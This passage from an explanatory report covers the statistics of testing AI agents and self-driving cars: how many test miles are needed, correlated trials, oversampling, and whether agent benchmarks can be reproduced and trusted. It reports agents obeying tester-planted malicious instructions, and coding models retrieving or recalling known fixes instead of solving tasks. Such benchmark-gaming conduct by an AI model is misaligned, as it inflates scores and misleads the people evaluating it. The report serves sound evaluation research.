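where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. The result is about 11 billion miles.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
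| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone. Switching from miles to simulated scenarios helps, but may not be enough. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) estimates that validation would still need about ten times as many scenarios as a developer could feasibly simulate.

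The number of years needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), calculated that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a reasonable objection to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years, but it doesn't help with approval, because the 100,000 cars would already be on the road.

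The required distance falls quickly when the difference is large or the event is more common. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, but Waymo could report a clear reduction in serious injury crashes after about 220 million miles because the difference was so large.

Another contributor to the discussion objects that nobody starts from complete ignorance about a car. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, so the better question is how much failure-free driving adds to their existing confidence. Counting that confidence can greatly reduce the test distance needed, but the conclusion then depends on how well founded the confidence was.

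The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. If the developer updates the software every month, no single version will cover hundreds of millions of miles. Miles driven with older versions are still evidence about the new one, but only to the extent that it behaves like them.

### When trials depend on one another

Trials in a real record are rarely independent. If a chatbot misunderstands a user at the start of a session, its later answers will probably be bad too. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent trials that would give as precise an estimate of the average as the record does.

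Take a record of 10,000 turns in 500 sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two turns in the same session. If 2% of all turns fail, this correlation means that when one turn has failed, any other turn in that session fails with probability 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 31%. Let σ² be the variance of a single turn. The variance of a session's total is the sum of the 20 variances and the covariances of the 20 × 19 ordered pairs:

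20σ² + 20 × 19 × 0.3σ² = 20σ² × 6.7

For independent turns it would be 20σ². The correlation makes the variance 6.7 times as large, so the record carries as much information as

10,000 / 6.7 ≈ 1,500 independent turns

For N turns in sessions of m turns each, where outcomes within a session have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. In the example, the standard error of the failure rate is 0.36 percentage points, but a tester who treated the turns as independent would report 0.14.

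Longer sessions add little information. If each of the 500 sessions had 40 turns instead of 20, the record would double to 20,000 turns, but the effective sample size would rise only from about 1,490 to 1,570. Adding another 500 sessions of 20 turns would double the effective sample size. Neighbouring turns are usually more alike than distant ones, so longer sessions help somewhat more than this calculation suggests. But the sessions may also depend on one another, for example because they took place during the same outage, and the effective sample size would then be lower than 1,490.

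If the test finds no failures, the tester can't estimate how strongly failures are correlated, but can apply the rule of three to whole sessions. With 500 independent sessions, this gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the share of sessions that contain a failure. If sessions are of equal length, the same bound holds for the failure rate per turn. Treating all 10,000 turns as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, which is 20 times lower.

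Dependence also affects whether a rare failure appears in the record at all. Suppose a failure still occurs once in 10 million conversations on average, but always in bursts of 100, so that a burst starts once in a billion conversations. An unbroken record of one million conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a case, compared with nearly 10% if failures occurred independently. If the tester draws a million conversations at random from a much longer period, the chance remains close to 10%. Sampling across time is therefore better for finding rare kinds of failure, but an unbroken stretch is needed to see how a failure develops. A tester can get some of both benefits by drawing many short stretches from different times.

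### Resampling whole sessions

Testers often calculate uncertainty with the bootstrap, the resampling method that Nicol and colleagues applied to news clicks. If the tester draws single turns, every simulated record will have independent turns and the uncertainty will come out too small. The remedy is to draw whole sessions:

1. Draw 500 sessions from the record at random, with replacement, and keep all the turns of each one.
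2. Calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The rest form a 95% interval.

Suppose 10 of the 500 sessions failed in all 20 turns and the others had no failures, for a failure rate of 2%. Drawing single turns would give an interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, but drawing whole sessions would widen it to roughly 0.8% to 3.2%, because the 200 failed turns came from only ten sessions.

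Records of traffic or news don't divide into sessions, so the tester has to cut them into blocks of time. Each block should be longer than the time over which events typically depend on each other, but longer blocks mean fewer of them. If most of the forecasting questions from one quarter depend on a single ceasefire, for example, the quarter is nearly one block, which leaves almost nothing to resample.

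Resampling also can't produce an event that the record doesn't contain. If the record has no failures, every simulated record also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three is the right method in that case.

### Oversampling risky cases

A tester who knows where failures are likely can test more of those cases and correct for the oversampling afterwards. This is *stratified sampling*, and the groups the cases are divided into are called strata. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 1 of every 1,000 risky conversations and 1 of every million others, so its overall rate is about 11 per million. The tester can run 100,000 conversations.

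| | Random sample | Half risky, half other |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations tested | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Other conversations tested | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected failures | 1.1 | 50 |

With 50 failures instead of one, the tester can study what they have in common. But 50 failures in 100,000 would suggest a rate of 500 per million, about 45 times too high. To correct this, the tester multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of real conversations. If all 50 failures are in the risky half, the estimate is

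0.01 × 50/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 10 per million

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give this sum in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* as the way to get from tests in each category to an overall failure rate. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose the same approach for vehicles, with crash severity as a further factor. Zhao and colleagues stress that coverage alone can't provide such a rate. A developer who has tested every category may still not know how often the system will fail, because that depends on how common each category is.

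The estimate of 10 per million is less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, with no failures in the 50,000 other conversations, the failure rate in that stratum could still be as high as 60 per million, six times the whole estimate. A single failure there would have tripled the estimate to about 30 per million. If the random sample contained one failure, it would give a lower upper bound on the overall rate, about 47 per million compared with roughly 70 with oversampling. Oversampling therefore works very well for studying failures where the tester already expects them, but the tester still needs plenty of ordinary cases in case the filter is wrong.

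Reweighting also can't cover a situation that is absent from the record, because there are no cases to draw more often and no observed frequency to use as a weight. The crash reconstructions from Chandler had this limitation, since no weighting of human crashes can represent crashes that only the software would cause. For rare conditions that occur together, a fitted model may supply the weight, but the weight then depends on the model's assumption about tail dependence.

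### Adding invented and adversarial tests

Invented tests can cover situations missing from the record, such as a mattress on a motorway or a new kind of malicious instruction. *Adversarial* tests search for inputs that make the system fail, often by changing an input repeatedly and keeping the versions that come closest to causing a failure.

Zhao and colleagues show when targeted tests find more faults than tests sampled at random from real driving. Suppose a fault lies in one of 100 categories of scenario, and the tester can run 10,000 tests. Targeted testing that divides them equally puts 100 in the faulty category. If that category makes up one in 10,000 real scenarios, random sampling would provide about one test of it. But if it makes up 30% of driving, random sampling would provide about 3,000, while most of the targeted tests would go to categories with no fault. Since either method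 can be better, it makes sense to use both.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of these may help less than repairing one fault that appears every month. But this argument is weaker for software that runs in many copies. With a million copies in use, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of operation would cause a failure about every two days.

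The main limit of invented tests is that they can't show how often events happen in real use. If an agent obeys 30 of 100 malicious instructions written by a tester, the 30% applies only to those instructions. Nobody knows how common such instructions will be in real use or how closely they will resemble the tester's, so the result can't show how often the agent will be hijacked. For deliberate attacks, even a rate measured in real use may soon be out of date, because attackers repeat whatever works.

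An invented test can contribute to a rate if a log supplies the missing frequency. Betschinske and colleagues describe splitting a dangerous event into a trigger and the system's response:

rate of failure = rate of the trigger × probability of failure given the trigger

Suppose an agent can delete the wrong files only after a tool has returned an incomplete list. A log shows, with 97.5% confidence, that tools return incomplete lists in at most 1 of 10,000 sessions. The tester then stages 3,700 incomplete lists and sees no wrong deletions, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives a failure rate of at most 1 in 10 million sessions, with at least 95% confidence overall. The tester would have needed 30 million real sessions to establish this bound without staging any incomplete lists.

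This works only if the failure has no other trigger and the staged lists are as hard for the agent as real ones. A log can help with the second condition by providing real incomplete lists to copy, but it can't rule out another trigger that nobody has seen. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including this one, and found none that could fully replace it.

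## Reproducibility: freezing, refreshing and sharing a test built from real data

A failure rate is of little use if nobody can reproduce it. A test is reproducible if the same system gets about the same score each time, different systems face the same conditions, and outsiders can run it too. Realism makes all three harder to achieve, because AI services behave a little differently each time, real events happen only once, and companies keep many of the best records private.

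### One system, repeated runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examines 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 isolated tasks that software engineers screened for quality. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the tester picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at *temperature* zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this remaining variation to the infrastructure that runs the model.

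Much of the variation between runs probably comes from tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 attempted each of 32 test cases five times with the same settings. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on each of 250 tasks in a set of 500, and always gets the same result on the rest. The standard deviation of its score is √(250 × 0.5 × 0.5)/500, or 1.6 percentage points. If two such agents run once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a lead of two or three points may be luck. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points would require about ten runs of each agent.

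*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends running each task several times and reporting two extra figures, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also adopts. These are the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the share it solves in all k attempts (pass^k). An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of solving it all three times.

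A tester could remove the variation by storing the model's replies and reusing them, but this would test only one of the many ways the agent might act, and customers will encounter the others. Even when two runs get the same score, the agent may have behaved differently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a coding test checks only the finished program, so two very different sessions can get the same result.

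### Two systems, the same conditions

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that how the machines are set up can change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. Some tasks may not run at all. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of those 477 tasks, or 70%, its score on the full set could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

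Equal conditions are even harder to arrange when comparing how well two agents find the cause of a cloud outage. A tester can break a live system in the same way for each agent, but one may still get a severe outage and the other a mild one, because the damage also depends on how busy the system is, how much spare capacity it has and which requests are being retried.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, avoid this by breaking the system once and saving what an investigator could have found out. They used Kubernetes, software that runs the parts of an application across a group of machines, and two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a railway ticket system with 41. They built each case as follows:

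1. A language model turns a general description of a fault into a plan for one of the applications, and an agent carries out the plan on a live four-machine cluster.
2. Another agent checks that the fault has taken effect and caused the expected symptoms. After three failed corrections, it rejects the case.
3. The builders run 12 diagnostic tools on every valid target and store the answers. A case has 599 stored answers on average for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket system.
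4. The agent under test receives a description of the symptoms and lists of possible components and fault types. It chooses which tools to use and gets the stored answers. A query that the builders didn't store returns an error or an empty result.

This produced 754 cases with 57 types of fault. Each agent can investigate in its own way without diverging from the record, because reading a log file doesn't change the system.

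On average, the eleven models tested identified both the right component and the right fault in 59% of cases for the shop and 49% for the ticket system. The best scores were 78% for the shop (GLM-5.1) and 68% for the ticket system (GPT-5). GPT-5 correctly diagnosed almost 90% of the easy and medium faults in the ticket system but none of the hard ones, in which the system slowed down while its parts could still appear healthy.

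In 33% of the shop cases, GPT-5 also gave a correct diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it. In a similar case, one agent saw the shop's product catalogue slow from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code. The agent had never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause. The list of possible faults makes such guesses easier, but an engineer in a real outage doesn't have one.

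### What the frozen system leaves out

The stored logs and alerts have timestamps, so an agent can see what happened from the last health check before the fault until the builders confirmed it. But the data stops there. If an agent checks memory use twice, ten minutes apart, it gets the same number, whereas an engineer with a real memory leak could watch it grow. Wang and colleagues exclude faults that need a long history to diagnose or that appear only later. The agent also can't restart a service to see whether that helps.

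The builders restore a clean system before each injection and verify one fault at a time, so faults never coincide by chance and the test has no bursts of failures like those in Google's data centres. They also rejected 46 of their 800 planned cases for lacking stable or diagnosable symptoms. This makes the scoring fairer but removes some intermittent faults, which real engineers have to deal with. The builders also decided how many cases of each type to include, so the 59% doesn't estimate the share of real outages that an agent could diagnose.

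### Real outages that nobody can investigate

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 950 public incident reports of real outages from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. A model receives the title and a short summary of an incident and has to name the cause and the remedy. Most of the reports were written after the repair, so the researchers first deleted sentences that gave away the answer.

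Predictions from three models for 125 incidents were graded by hand. The models got 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the remedies right. Only 7 of the 99 correct causes matched the report precisely, and nearly all the others left out details.

Automatic scoring by similarity of wording was misleading. In one incident, a change to the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented Google's customers from attaching files to support requests. The model's diagnosis wrongly named a backend service, API or database as the cause, but it scored well because it repeated the description of the symptoms.

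The 26.4% may reflect the limits of the summaries as much as those of the models. An engineer on duty would open the logs and look at recent changes, but the system as it was during the outage no longer exists. An engineer given only the same few sentences might not do much better. Neither study tested the leading models of autumn 2026, so both sets of scores are out of date.

The reports contain real cascades of failures, but the test makes little use of their order. Tran and colleagues recorded a timeline of updates for 845 of the 950 incidents but did not show it to the models. When one fault affected several services and produced duplicate reports with the same incident number, they kept only the earliest. This is the right way to count incidents, but it discards some of the evidence of how a fault spread. Every entry has a start and an end time, so a researcher could still look for outages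 that overlapped, including those at different companies.

A tester could combine the two approaches by using the reports to decide which faults to inject together, and by saving a series of snapshots instead of one. The series would need little storage, since a snapshot of the ticket system averages 8.75 MiB and one per minute for an hour would take about 525 MiB. But the tester would have to invent the many details the reports leave out, and the snapshots would no longer apply once the agent tried a repair.

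### How a public test wears out

Anyone can repeat a test on a frozen public record, but developers may also train their models on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this, in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to elicit memorized details from other models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks in training, but doesn't measure how much the exposure raised their scores.

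GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One could be solved only by using a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

An agent can also find the answer during the test, as forecasting agents can when a search engine returns later news. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, studied this on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. It found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

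Opus's score dropped by 14 points, much less than the 55 or so it would have lost by failing every task whose answer it had copied (63% of its successes). The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of them from training. Closing off the internet also makes the test less realistic, since programmers look things up all the time.

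A record becomes less like current use over time, even if nobody trains on it. The old WildChat conversations, for example, contain little that could test an agent. A tester can replace old events with recent ones, but then a change in the score may come from the new events rather than the system.

### Faulty scoring in tests taken from real work

OpenAI's audits also found that many tasks had defective scoring. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 tasks (27.6%) that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only solutions that shared particular details with the original. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a tool to read type information in Python programs, and its tests failed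 unless the solution contained a function named "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it overstates the problem for the whole set. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the remaining differences between leading models could then come from memory or lucky guesses about names. The audit did not examine the other 362 tasks, some of which may have tests that are too lenient.

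OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 (39%) for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

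If 200 tasks are broken, 72.6% of the set is sound. But the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a model had passed at least 56 of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. In others, the model may have guessed or copied what the tests required. Broken tasks can therefore make a score too high as well as too low.

This problem arises because developers wrote those descriptions and tests for one another, often after a long discussion. They wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to evaluate other solutions to the same problem. The log therefore shows that the original developer's change was acceptable, but not which other changes would have been.

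### What privacy removes

Developers can't simply publish records of private conversations. For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI left out users who had not agreed to this use of their data, and used software to remove account identifiers and personal information from the remaining conversations. These safeguards are necessary, but they change which conversations the test includes and what those conversations contain.

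Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the name on an invoice matches the name on a contract. If anonymization software replaces two different names with the same placeholder, the mismatch disappears and the correct answer changes. Removing account identifiers can also hide that two conversations came from the same person, so the test loses a problem that developed over several days.

Asking for consent changes whose conversations are in the record. Suppose the users who refuse make up 20% of conversations and discuss more sensitive matters, so the model fails 30 times per 100,000 replies with them and 10 times with everyone else. The failure rate measured from the record would be 10 per 100,000, when the true rate is 14. A comparison of two models may still be valid if both do worse on the missing conversations by about the same factor, but the estimate of harm will be too low.

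Companies also choose what to disclose about outages. Tran and colleagues considered nine cloud services and dropped three because most of their reports lacked detail about causes or remedies. They also dropped Amazon because it had published only 17 reports. They then removed individual reports that lacked useful information about the cause or remedy. Outages that engineers never fully understood are therefore probably underrepresented, although help with them may be the most valuable.

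OpenAI publishes only overall rates and statistical comparisons, not the conversations. An outsider can check the arithmetic but can't look for mistakes by the grader or run a competitor's model on the same prefixes.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy satisfies all three demands.

| Remedy | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned snapshots | The same conditions for every system, and old versions to return to | Later events, and secrecy once the snapshot is public |
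| Rolling window of recent events | Current use, and events too recent for the training data | Direct comparison between periods |
| Hidden test set | Some protection from training and copying | Outside checks of the tasks and scoring |
| Trusted outside access | An independent check of private records | Repetition by anybody without access |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Protection from adjusting a forecast to fit the result | An exact repeat, because the real outcome occurs only once |

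Versioned snapshots work best when the builders can reproduce the events. If a Kubernetes update changes how a fault appears, Wang and colleagues can inject the affected faults again and publish a new version, but nobody can rerun a real outage from 2022.

With a rolling window, testers can make scores from different periods more comparable by running an old system on the new events. Suppose one agent scored 60% on the spring tasks and a newer one scores 66% on the autumn tasks. If the older agent scores 64% on the autumn tasks, only two of the six points come from a better agent. This works only if the older agent is still available. Tran and colleagues could not use the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from earlier studies of incident reports because those models had been deprecated.

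OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately. For public sets, it recommends password protection and *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let developers find test files in their training data and remove them. These work only if developers cooperate. Secrecy can also hide a test's faults. Outsiders could find faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. The news site The Decoder notes that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped the test before OpenAI's audit, after finding that models copied solutions. In a hidden set, the same share of broken tasks might have gone unnoticed. The owner of a hidden set could reduce this risk by publishing a random sample of tasks and removing them from the test.

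Giving a trusted outside auditor access to private logs is more suitable than publishing them. The auditor could work inside the company, inspect the graders' decisions and count what the privacy filter removed. Other people would still have to trust the auditor, and a second auditor may be unable to repeat the work if the company has since deleted the conversations.

Registering a forecast requires no access to the log. Registration kept Williams and colleagues from adjusting their GPT-5.4 forecasts afterwards, but the developer still measured the outcome with its own graders. A forecast also loses much of its value if the developer changes the method before checking it, as happened with GPT-5.5. An auditor with access to the log could measure the outcome independently, so it would make sense to require both a registered forecast and an audit.
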